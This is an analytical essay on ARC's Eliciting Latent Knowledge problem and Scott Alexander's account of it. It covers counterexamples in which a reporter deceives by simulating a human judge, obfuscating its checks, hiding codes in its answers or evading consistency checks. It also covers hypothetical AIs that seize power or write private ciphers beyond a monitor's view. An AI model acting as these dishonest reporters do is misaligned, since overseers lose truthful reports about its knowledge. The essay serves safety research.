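The breaker replies with a reporter that contains a description of the real predictor. Before answering each question, it compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor with this description. If they match, it answers as a human simulator would. Otherwise, it gives a nonsense answer. Each check takes very little time, but if the predictor is even slightly different, some of the answers will be inconsistent. The reporter therefore works with exactly one predictor, and because the logarithm of 1 is zero, it gets the best possible score on the new term.

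Alexander describes this reporter correctly but then makes a slip. He writes that it "would do better under a complexity penalty" because it works only with the exact pattern it was given. That is why it does well under the many-predictors penalty, but a complexity penalty would penalise it for memorising the predictor.

The table gives both penalties in millions of bits. The upper half continues the example above. In the lower half, the predictor takes only 1 million bits to describe, but the translator is the same size as before.

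| Size of predictor | Reporter | Complexity | Many-predictors term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Direct translator | 50 | 51 | 101 |
| 100 | Ordinary human simulator | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| 100 | Simulator that memorises the predictor | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| 1 | Direct translator | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | Ordinary human simulator | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | Simulator that memorises the predictor | 3 | 0 | 3 |

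With the larger predictor, the memorising simulator scores best on the many-predictors term and worst on complexity. With the smaller predictor, it is less complex than the translator (3 million bits versus 50 million), but only because there is so little to memorise, and it is still more complex than the ordinary simulator. Alexander's sentence would be correct if it said "this penalty" instead of "a complexity penalty".

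The slip matters because it hides the condition the counterexample depends on. Christiano and colleagues say the memorising reporter defeats the combined penalty only if the predictor is simple to describe. The predictor must also have a huge number of nodes, or translating it would be easy. A model of low-level physics could meet both conditions, since it might contain a vast number of atoms that all follow the same few laws. But a good predictor must also represent how the atoms start out, including which arrangements of them are people, and that information includes everything it has learned about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the strategy work, though they say the question isn't completely settled.

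The post says only that the strategy "ultimately won't work". In its report, however, ARC sees significant promise in the strategy when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, and says this seems to be the typical case.

Two contest entrants tried to close the loophole by also penalising any reporter that people could easily turn into one that works with many predictors. The memorising simulator seems easy to convert, since removing its check would leave an ordinary simulator. ARC's *ELK prize results* responds that the reporter's program could be obfuscated, or scrambled so thoroughly that finding and removing the check would be harder than training a new simulator from scratch. A scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a translator.

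### Compressing what the predictor knows

Alexander retells only one contest entry, which proposes giving the reporter less information. One AI compresses the security AI's internal state. Another AI, a known human simulator, tries to use the compressed version to answer questions such as which traps went off. When it no longer can, people assume that the compression has removed everything a human simulator could use, including what the camera shows. They then give the compressed version to the reporter. If the reporter can answer the questions that the simulator couldn't, they conclude that the reporter is honest.

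ARC's version has no known human simulator. A compressor reduces the predictor's state to a short summary, Z, and a reporter must be able to answer a large set of questions from Z. A third model, the reconstructor, tries to predict the footage from Z, and the training score penalises the compressor if the reconstructor succeeds. Alternatively, people could just require Z to be as small as possible.

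Suppose the only questions are which of four places the diamond is in and whether someone has tampered with the camera. Three bits are enough to record the answers, two for the place and one for the tampering. Nobody could reconstruct a video from three bits, so a reporter that needed to see the video couldn't answer. An honest reporter could answer both questions from a summary that recorded "in a robber's pack" and "tampered".

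The reconstructor improves on the test in the post because people can measure its success by comparing the reconstruction with the footage they have. For Alexander's version, they would first need a model they knew was a human simulator, which he admits is hard to get. He was probably following the entrants' own account, since he says they discuss ways to get one and ARC's summary doesn't mention any. Both versions rely on the same idea, but "then you know it's honest" is too strong for either. ARC describes only a hope that honest answers would still score well and that missing information would make it harder for a reporter to answer in any other way.

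Alexander says that ARC came up with a "heroically perverse compression scheme" to defeat the proposal, and refers readers elsewhere for the details. In this scheme, the compressor has access to the predictor's whole state, including the forecast footage, so it can itself simulate a human before compressing anything. In the photo case, it predicts that a person would believe the diamond was in the vault and the camera was fine, and stores those two answers in Z. The reconstructor still can't recover the video, and the reporter reads out the wrong answers without simulating anyone.

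This may even be the best way to compress. The compressor can work out how probable a person would find each combination of answers and give the shortest codes to the most likely ones. It can also discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, such a code is substantially shorter than any that would help a direct translator.

ARC wasn't sure that any real compressor could do this, however. The most straightforward method works out what a person would think of every possible world. If worlds differed in only 40 yes-or-no facts, there would be about 1.1 trillion of them. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but the breaker has to assume that one exists here too, and ARC counted that as an additional pessimistic assumption. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.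 Alexander does say that ARC was "not quite sure", but his joke suggests that the scheme was far-fetched, while ARC's doubt was about how much computing it would take.

### The penalties Alexander left out

Alexander calls his three strategies a representative sample of about a dozen. That count is about right, since ARC's report covers the simplest proposal, three ways to get better labels, five penalties, and three more complex approaches in an appendix. Alexander explains two of the five penalties. The others concern computing time, "downstream" variables and consistency, and ARC was more hopeful about these three than about a plain complexity penalty.

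A penalty on computing time is meant to favor the translator, which can look an answer up, while the simulator has to do inference in a person's whole model to answer even one question. This penalty need not fail in the same way as the complexity penalty. Even if the translator has to look at a great many nodes in a predictor with 10¹³ of them, it can reuse the inference the predictor has already done. A simulator that always makes the best inference it can has to start again in human terms, which may take longer and longer as the problems get harder.

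The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. The predictor might also fail on the hardest ones, such as breaking a code, so the translator would gain nothing. People would need questions that are hard to answer by interpreting the footage in human terms but easy for someone who knows what really happened. Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, since they can't rule out that someone could design such questions.

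The penalty on downstream variables relies on the predictor computing the forecast footage last, which makes a reporter that uses the footage suspicious. The proposal is to penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads, as well as for its own computation. Suppose the predictor simulates events minute by minute, using one unit of computation per minute. A robber tampers with the camera and takes the diamond in minute 5, and in minute 60 his fake screen rips, revealing the theft. The translator can answer after 5 units, but the simulator needs all 60 because whether a person will notice the theft depends on what happens in minute 60.

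This gives the translator a large advantage, but the breaker can reverse the order. Suppose a robber disables the camera in minute 3, so thoroughly that nobody will ever find out, and decides in minute 5 whether to take the diamond. By minute 3, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it actually is. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it found good evidence either that the diamond was safe or that people would think so. It would answer "safe" at minute 3, before the translator had an answer. Training could produce such a reporter if this shortcut ever saved time on the training questions.

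Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many runs. In ARC's example, a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, can corrupt the camera. When the building does this, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence of the diamond 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about 50% of runs. People don't know that the action can corrupt the camera, so they give tampering and a successful defence a probability of 1% each. When they see a safe diamond, they therefore consider the two explanations equally likely.

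Over many runs, the simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25%. If these were unrelated, it would report both in about 6% of runs, but it does so in fewer than 1%, because either explanation makes the other unnecessary. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of runs and a successful defence in 1%, and it reports both about as often as chance would suggest. People could penalise the simulator's suspicious pattern without knowing what happened in any single run.

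The breaker replies with a reporter that looks for such patterns in its own answers and adjusts them. To adjust them correctly, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times to do this would take a lot of computation. But it might manage with a rough model twice the size of the human model, even when the predictor is a trillion times the human model's size. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and think that some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage in computing time.

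The omission makes the post's account of penalties more discouraging than ARC's. Apart from the contest entry, the post describes one penalty that backfires and one that a cheating reporter defeats, so readers might reasonably conclude that penalties cannot work. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalties based on speed gave the translator a meaningful advantage, though none solved the problem. They hoped to improve these penalties until even a bad reporter had to do some direct translation internally to save time. People might then be able to extract that part and use it alone.

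If someone gave ARC a powerful AI tomorrow, ARC would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if even one of them reported tampering. If 20 reporters each had an independent 10% chance of being honest about a dangerous plan, at least one would report the tampering about 88% of the time. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because a very large predictor could defeat several penalties at once. The method would also fail if training rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms.

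## How the post judged the problem's prospects

Alexander gives no odds of his own that anyone will solve ELK. Near the end of his Astral Codex Ten post, he quotes ARC's enthusiasm for the problem, then a much longer criticism by Nate Soares, then an estimate by Mark Xu. Soares had published the criticism in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* on 12 July 2022, thirteen days before Alexander's post.

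### The sharp left turn

The criticism depends on the "sharp left turn," a term that Alexander doesn't explain. Soares uses it for the point when, he expects, an AI's abilities will start to extend far beyond its training but whatever made it behave well won't. The result would be an AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that can quickly become highly capable in many new areas.

Suppose an AI with an ELK head attached makes this jump during training. Its new abilities may have come from some process other than gradient descent, much as humanity's technological knowledge exploded because it accumulated in culture, not genes. Developers then might not be able to use gradient descent to correct the AI's bad behavior, or at least not easily and quickly.

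The AI may also develop concepts that the head can't interpret. Soares imagines scientists scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex, and their methods work well up through the primates. Then the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, and the scanners are little help in interpreting thoughts about topology.

If the head does keep up, it can interpret an alien mind, which probably takes a lot of ability. The developers then have a second powerful system and need a way to keep it honest through its own jump in ability. Soares concludes that the plan assumes most abilities come from "the slow grind of gradient descent", and so assumes that the hard part of the problem won't arise.

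### Whose plan Soares was answering

In the original, Soares argues with imaginary versions of other researchers. His opponent on ELK is "Imaginary Ryan", based on Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand the problem.

The imaginary Greenblatt would train the main AI together with an ELK head that reports as soon as the AI starts to consider deception. A third system, the adversary, would use these reports to expose the bad behavior so that gradient descent could remove it. He argues that gradient descent should be able to decode any intelligence it can create.

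Soares was therefore answering a plan that uses an ELK head but isn't ARC's. ARC's questions are about facts in the outside world, and its report leaves aside what an AI is trying to do. Alexander starts quoting just after the imaginary Greenblatt has spoken, so his readers get no explanation of "an adversary" or "this proposal". Soares's mention of "Truthful AI" refers to an earlier dialogue, though readers would probably take it as a reference to the title of Alexander's post. In that dialogue, Soares argues that truth is a harder training target than diamonds, partly because someone has to decide what an AI may honestly leave out.

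Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals and that he hadn't asked most of the people involved for feedback, but Alexander doesn't mention this.

The quotation fits Alexander's account of ELK better than ARC's. He suggests asking an AI whether an action will lead to murder and, if it says yes, trying to "debug and retrain it", which is close to the plan Soares attacks.

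The point about concepts applies to ARC, since ontology mismatch is the main difficulty in its report. But elsewhere in his post, Soares praises John Wentworth's research for working on the real problem, because it seems aimed at identifying an AI's concepts in a way that still works when the AI changes how it models the world. ARC was looking for something similar, so by that standard its work deserved more credit than the quoted passage suggests.

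### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered Soares in a long comment, which Alexander doesn't mention. Christiano agreed that abilities could come from somewhere other than gradient descent and gave four examples. An AI might search internally for good hypotheses or plans. Patterns of thought that gain influence inside the network might spread, as in natural selection. The AI might deliberately improve how it thinks, or deploy new algorithms that have their own dangers.

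He thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal. For internal search, training has to reward the AI for keeping its own search aligned, and an aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively expected ARC's approaches to meet the first requirement if they worked at all. An AI that was deliberately improving itself and was aligned so far would try to stay aligned. It might fail, but he compared this to the problems future humans will face, which people today can prepare them for but can't solve in advance.

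Christiano replied to the second objection that the reporter isn't a separate AI trying to decode a finished mind. ARC usually asks how training could find a good reporter after a single step of gradient descent, given a good one before it. This makes a sudden loss of understanding less likely, but every step has to work. If each of a million steps had an independent one-in-a-million chance of making the reporter permanently dishonest, the reporter would have only about a 37% chance of still being honest at the end.

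His main complaint was that Soares was too vague about what the AI would be computing after the jump, why that computation would still match reality, and why the reporter would stop matching it. He had gone through concrete cases and found no problem that looked fatal.

A commenter objected that turning a vague difficulty into a concrete one might itself be the hard part, in which case Christiano's method would always miss it. Christiano compared this to a skeptic telling a cryptographer, who is trying to stop a known type of attack, that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The skeptic may be right, but the cryptographer can't act on the advice.

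Another commenter described a language model that writes down hypotheses, tests them, saves the results and gradually becomes more capable without further gradient descent. It might write its notes in a private cipher. This is the clearest version of Soares's first objection in the discussion, and ARC could test a proposal against it. A reporter could still read the values the network computes while it reads its notes, but the reporter's training might not have prepared it to interpret them.

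Christiano makes the stronger argument about concepts, because Soares supports a sudden loss of understanding mainly with an analogy. The argument about where abilities come from is less settled. Christiano's answers rely partly on methods that ARC hadn't yet found, and he doesn't show that a sharp left turn won't happen.

### What ELK would and would not solve

Christiano and colleagues divide alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means finding a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximize. Inner alignment means making sure the trained AI pursues the intended goal and doesn't just behave well during training.

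They illustrate the first part with Cakey, an AI trained to bake delicious cakes, which people score from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is smart enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. The developers want Cakey's knowledge without training Cakey. They could search for instructions that would let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might include an opaque simulation of the world, and the developers would need ELK to find out whether the people in it were alive. With that information, people could score predicted futures and train a new AI on the scores.

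People would compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow and choose which one to trust with further decisions, so nobody would have to judge the distant future directly. For example, they might prefer a version that had eaten to one that had missed a meal. The chosen version would pick a successor in the same way, and so on, until one understood enough to judge the long-term consequences. This approach depends on several assumptions, including that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe while it pursues complex plans.

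ARC thought ELK contained much of the difficulty of this plan. But Christiano and colleagues wrote that the plan wouldn't remove the danger even if everyone carried it out perfectly, because the new AI might behave well in training and seek power once it was in use. They hoped the techniques needed for ELK would help here too, since both problems require training to prefer an honest system over another with the same loss. They also listed issues that ELK leaves out, such as the incoherence of human values and the design of milder forms of optimization.

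Alexander quotes ARC's statement that with a worst-case solution "we no longer have to rely on hope", and that this is its "Plan A". The hope is either that ELK will turn out to be easy in practice, or that weaker AIs will help people reach safety before it matters. His quotation skips the part about outer and inner alignment, so readers learn that ARC considered ELK very important, but not what it was for or what would remain to be done. This makes Soares seem to have found a gap that ARC had overlooked, although ARC had already said that ELK wouldn't be enough.

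### The odds

In the report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that solving ELK in the worst case is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. His co-authors had different views.

Alexander includes only Xu's estimate from April 2022, not the other two figures. After about nine months on the problem, Xu thought ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't hit a core obstruction. He still considered a full worst-case solution plausible, giving it "maybe 1/3rd chance?"

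The two estimates come from different people and may be of different things, so they don't show that ARC's confidence fell from a half to a third in four months. Christiano estimated the chance that a solution is possible, while Xu may have meant the chance that ARC would find one. If Xu meant that and agreed with Christiano's 50%, he was quite optimistic, giving ARC a two-thirds chance of finding a solution if one exists.

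Christiano's one-year forecast is hard to score. By the end of 2022, ARC had changed its approach considerably, but it had neither solved ELK nor found a fundamental reason why it couldn't be solved. Any single outcome would also be weak evidence about whether a 25% forecast was accurate.

### From reporters to explanations

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center proposed a new approach that didn't need a reporter. It checks whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the normal reason. Suppose f(x) is a number calculated from the predictor's output in situation x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and E[f] is the average of f over cases that people trust. For a new situation x*, people want to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that explain the variation in f among the trusted cases.

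ARC's approach requires a definition of "explanation" that is weaker than proof, since nobody expects to prove how a large network behaves. ARC tried to base one on heuristic arguments, which start from the assumption that quantities are independent, with the estimate revised when a connection is found. Suppose each of two cameras shows a diamond 90% of the time. If they were independent, both would show one at the same time 81% of the time. If the real figure is 90%, the explanation might be that they are filming the same diamond. If someone has tampered with both cameras, their pictures still agree, but that explanation no longer applies. ARC described formalizing this presumption of independence as central to its approach to ELK.

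The new approach also addressed something closer to Soares's concern. In one of ARC's examples, a model whose goal is to produce paperclips predicts videos accurately during training in order to survive. Once in use, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. ARC hoped to detect the change by recognizing that the predictions now varied for a different reason. But detection might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe. ARC also saw a good chance that no method could find the necessary explanations.

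ARC has since moved to a more basic problem and now describes its research as producing formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior. Much of its work in 2025 and 2026 is on estimating a network's average output by analyzing the network's calculations. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its methods for simple networks with random parameters.

The obvious alternative is sampling: running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. If a network succeeds half the time, 100 runs give a typical error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 runs give about 0.5 points. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. ARC conjectures that estimates based on analysis can improve faster than sampling does as computing power increases.

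In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still connects this work to alignment. He hopes to explain why a model behaves well in training, predict when it will stop behaving well, and use those predictions to define a better loss. The idea closest to ARC's 2022 approach, a loss that depends on the causes of what people observe, now appears only in a footnote. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on it recently because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all.

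Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC a 10% chance of success. That estimate concerns different goals from his 50% estimate in 2021 and includes a deadline, so it does not update the earlier one, and the 2021 question is still open.

He also still seems to disagree with Soares about sudden jumps. He expects the changes remaining before broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. He thinks a model that hacks a website to get reward could become one that tries to take over a government just by getting smarter.

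### An impossibility theorem and what it allows

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a June 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues, proves a narrower theorem than its title suggests and doesn't fully answer the 2021 question. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the AI's decisions and its reward. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

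They assume shared variables, which let them set ontology mismatch aside, and they assume that every question clearly refers to one variable. They also assume that the AI is "robustly capable", meaning that it gives the best possible answers for its goal no matter how circumstances change.

They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will imitate the evaluator. Random mistakes need not have this effect. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator, provided the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable AIs over others.

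The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad result. It would hold even if training produced an honest AI 999 times out of 1,000. It also doesn't cover methods that favor one capable AI over another, as ARC's penalties on complexity and computing time are meant to do. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues limit the impossibility result to strategies that depend only on the AI's behavior, and they suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to provide feedback.

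They have therefore proved a version of ARC's argument against its simplest proposal. This is useful because that argument had been informal, but it is no reason to lower Christiano's 50% estimate.

Experiments may reveal more about whether ELK is difficult in practice. Friedl and colleagues cite *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* (2024), by Mallen and colleagues, as an example of using models with hidden knowledge to test ways of extracting it. They also cite *Activation oracles* (2025), in which Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain the numerical values inside neural networks. Researchers can score such methods when they already know what a model is hiding, but not in the case that worries ARC most, where the model has worked out something nobody else knows.

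## Whether the blog drew outsiders to the prize contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was paying for the kind of strategy that Alexander described in July. To win a prize, a strategy didn't have to solve ELK, but it had to survive every counterexample ARC had already described. If defeating it required a new assumption about the world, the strategy would win at least $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew and for new counterexamples.

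ARC listed nine features of its worst case, and a winning strategy had to work in a world with all nine, unless the entrant could argue that some were impossible or contradicted each other. One feature was that after some kinds of tampering, nothing anyone does will reveal that something is wrong. If ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments during the contest, later entries had to work in that case too.

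To make up for this, ARC promised to try to answer every clarifying question, "no matter how 'dumb'", and to comment on rough outlines sent by email. It said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it would also pay for ideas it already knew.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The 32 prizes came to $250,000, an average of about $7,800. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten makes a small error by attributing the whole $274,000 to those 32 prizes.

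Alexander also writes that ARC offered "a free trip to California to meet with the other winners". The contest rules don't mention a trip, but there is good evidence that ARC later planned something like it. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes grants made by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other things. One grant was to ARC for a research and networking event where the contest's winners would share their work and meet professional alignment researchers. The highlights list the grant as $72,000 in July 2022, the month of Alexander's post, while the longer write-up lists it as $54,543. Neither gives a location, though California is plausible because ARC worked in Berkeley. Alexander was probably right about the event but wrong to list it among the contest's incentives, at least as ARC first announced them.

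### What separated a prize from a mention

The contest set a high standard. The largest group of winning ideas came from several entrants who proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could vary its answers by picking at random among the stories a person would find compatible with the footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals got $1,000.

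Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter only if its answers helped another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal values. Random answers would be much less useful for that. The breaker replied that the reporter could hide a code in its wording. With two natural ways to phrase each answer, 20 answers could carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million messages, and still tell people nothing true about the diamond. ARC thought such a channel would essentially always exist, so it gave this proposal only a mention too.

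Some entrants closed the channel by limiting the reporter to short answers and checking that the answers were consistent with each other. ARC could still break these proposals, but only by assuming that the reporter could hide its code in facts people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantive extra assumption, so these entrants won prizes.

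Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award in the first round, for a different approach. He proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. For example, a robber might put up a fake screen in one second, then try again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, too fast for the camera to catch. A human simulator reports a theft the first nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, although the ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical. ARC replied that the predictor might store what it knows as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the stored values but greatly changes what they describe.

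A few winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, so that each reporter needed only a small update from the last. This resembles Christiano's later answer to Soares about keeping a reporter honest one step at a time. ARC objected that a predictor might develop a second, quite different way of forecasting, and that adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler than learning to translate it.

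ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches ARC had also considered. Of the 29 entries it lists by name, 16 proposed making the reporter useful to another AI.

### The notice in the open thread

Alexander's January notice on Astral Codex Ten, about 200 words long, was the first item in that week's thread. He told readers that ARC would pay for good ideas about making an AI truthful in a "contrived hard-to-understand fictional scenario" about a stolen diamond, and that it might also offer jobs. He added that the contest was "secretly" an attempt to get people learning about ARC's ideas and to see who would suit alignment research, though ARC had published much the same purpose in its rules.

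The notice was aimed at technically trained outsiders. Alexander quoted Mark Xu's description of a "good fit" for alignment research as someone with, for example, a degree in mathematics or computer science who hadn't really engaged with alignment before. Such a person should be able to understand the question in 10 to 20 hours and have a plausible answer after another 10.

The quotation matches a comment from an ARC employee under Karnofsky's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee divided the time into about 10 hours with ARC's report, 10 hours resolving confusions, and 10 hours trying to come up with a proposal. For people who had already thought a lot about alignment, the comparable figure was 2 to 8 hours in total. The employee also warned that taking longer did not rule someone out as a good researcher. Alexander left out that warning, so a slower reader could easily have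 taken the hours as a cut-off.

Someone who saw the notice when it appeared could realistically have put in thirty hours, or about an hour a day until the deadline. But Alexander didn't mention the deadline or explain ELK. Readers had to follow his links to the contest and to Karnofsky's appeal for both.

The blog offered ARC a somewhat different audience from the forums where its researchers usually posted. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $22,000 to support meetups of the blog's readers. Bergal and colleagues report that Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, thought these meetups were among the best candidates for new communities whose norms overlap with those of effective altruism but differ substantially. He also noted that many of them have no great ambition to affect the long-term future.

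### Karnofsky's explanation and Alexander's

A reader who followed the second link in January got an explanation of ELK that was in some ways closer to ARC's than the one Alexander published in July. Karnofsky begins with a short version in which people use rewards to train an AI to tell the truth about whether a robber took the diamond. He says in a footnote that he is using "reward" loosely and would have written "loss function" if he had thought lay readers would understand it, but Alexander gives no such warning.

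Karnofsky's appendix consists mostly of edited excerpts from ARC's report, so it keeps the predictor, the search for good-looking footage, and the argument that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Alexander's version of the vault has none of these. Karnofsky, like ARC, gives labelling errors less attention than the fact that truth-telling and imitating a human judge fit the training data equally well. He mentions only in brackets that imitation does better if the judge makes mistakes.

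Scott Alexander also explains the builder-breaker game, because he wants his readers to play it. He tells them that they need only one plausible move, which may fail like the earlier ones. He also gives a better idea of why an honest reporter would be useful, since people could ask it whether they had overlooked anything that would change their minds. That question is broader than asking where the diamond is, and it helps explain why ARC thought a solution to ELK would make other alignment problems easier.

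Alexander's post is much better on other points. Karnofsky has no equivalent of the broken mirror and doesn't go through individual strategies or show how they fail. He sends readers to ARC's report for that, and warns them that it is "extremely dense" and that most people will spend more than half their time working out the rules. One person commented that they understood Karnofsky's post well but found ARC's examples and vocabulary overwhelming, and suggested a class over Zoom. Alexander's account of three strategies and their counterexamples, which came out six months later, would have helped this person a lot.

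### When the entries arrived

The Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in its first round, which closed a few days before the notice appeared. If ARC counted entries the same way in its final total of 197 proposals, about 167 of them, or 85%, came after that round closed.

ARC received fewer than three proposals a day in the first eleven days of the contest and about five a day in the following month. At the earlier rate, it would have received roughly 87 more proposals by the deadline, about 80 fewer than it did. The blog's readers could have sent those 80. If one in every hundred of the 7,341 people who answered its 2022 survey had sent in a proposal, that would have been 73 proposals, but one in a thousand would have been only seven, too few to notice.

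But most of the increase would probably have happened anyway. People tend to submit close to a deadline, especially when they need 30 hours to prepare. Karnofsky himself spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on his proposals. Someone who read his appeal in the first week of January and worked for an hour a day would have finished 30 hours of work in early February. In the comments on the appeal, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism announced plans to take the week of 23 January off work for the contest. ARC's first-round results also advertised the contest by showing that people were already winning as much as $20,000.

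The entrant who later criticised ARC's worst-case standard had recently moved to Berkeley, and recalled weekend retreats devoted to ELK and conversations about training strategies over lunch and dinner. This entrant invited a friend from a university group to come and work on the problem. The friend later moved to Berkeley and became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. The contest clearly drew people into the field, but this person came through a friend's invitation.

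ARC's published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A daily count of entries would have helped, since a jump a week or two after the notice would be hard to attribute to the deadline. Asking entrants where they had heard of the contest would have helped more.

### An earlier prize for alignment work

An earlier contest on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Prize, attracted far fewer entrants than the ELK contest, which might suggest that the ELK contest had some unusual source of entrants. The earlier prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019 and rewarded good work on alignment in general.

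| Contest | Entries | Awards | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ELK contest | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 mentions | $274,000 |

ARC received nearly five times as many entries as the best round of the earlier AI Alignment Prize, but it paid out about 18 times as much. ARC got 0.7 entries for every $1,000 paid, compared with 1.7 for the AI Alignment Prize over its four rounds.

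The comparison is rough because entrants respond to the money on offer and can't know the eventual payout. The contests also asked for different things. ARC gave people one problem, worked examples and feedback, and didn't require finished research. The organisers of the earlier prize thought its lack of prestige and the time it took to run had held it back. ARC had more money and a well-known founder, and one of the most prominent people in effective altruism was urging others to enter. These advantages could explain the 197 entries even if the blog drew no one.

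### Who won

The awards give a better idea of how many successful entrants the notice could have reached. The Alignment Research Center says eight people won $70,000 in the first round, but it lists only seven names. It apparently counted Jacob Hilton twice because he won once alone and once with Holly Mandel. All of them had submitted proposals before the notice appeared. So had Karnofsky, whose proposals would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board.

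ARC had also given retroactive prizes to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit, who had posted ideas before the contest began.

The Alignment Research Center's final results list 32 people, including Karnofsky and an anonymous entrant called "P". Eight had taken part before the notice, either in the first round or through a retroactive prize. Another eight already worked on AI safety or had done so for years: Carl Shulman, James Payor and Beth Barnes; Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Mary Phuong of DeepMind; Abram Demski of Soares's institute; and Nate Thomas, who ran the alignment research group Redwood Research.

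This leaves 16 people whom the notice could have introduced to ELK. The number it did introduce is probably much smaller, since some of the 16 also had connections to the field and any of them could have heard about the contest elsewhere. One of the 16, the astrophysicist Adam Jermyn, was close to the kind of person Xu had described.

Not everyone who won a prize before the notice was an insider. Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics. Another early prizewinner, apparently one of the four retroactive ones, commented on LessWrong that they had been on the site for about a month and hadn't expected an award. ARC could therefore find newcomers without Astral Codex Ten. Hilton was already an established researcher who had co-written TruthfulQA, the likely source of Alexander's mirror example. He later joined ARC, making him the contest's most obvious recruit, but the notice hadn't brought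 him in.

ARC named only the winners, so if the blog mainly brought in beginners, most of them would be missing from the list. Assuming one award per proposal, 141 proposals were unsuccessful. The success rate fell from roughly a quarter in the first round to about 15% afterwards, as one would expect if later entrants were less experienced. This is weak evidence, though, because ARC admitted that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest.

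### What entrants said about how they came

Nobody who commented on Karnofsky's appeal mentioned Astral Codex Ten. Several people described their backgrounds and the time they had spent, because a commenter had asked for this. A software engineer with about 15 years' experience, who remembered a little about neural networks from school, had spent perhaps eight hours on ARC's report and planned to take a day off to continue. The engineer wrote that this was the first time they had felt they might be able to contribute to alignment. A machine-learning engineer had thought of two strategies in two hours but didn't want to waste ARC's time. ARC replied that it would like to see the strategies.

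Alexander was addressing people like these, and some of them may have been his readers. But his notice linked to Karnofsky's appeal, so a reader from the blog would have arrived at the same page as everyone else and might have credited Karnofsky.

The discussion of the Alignment Research Center's first-round results is much shorter, and nobody there names the blog either. One unsuccessful entrant wrote of "fumbling down (what seem to be) blind alleys" but had learned some basics of modern machine learning in the process. This is good evidence that the contest taught a beginner something, but the entrant didn't say how they found the contest.

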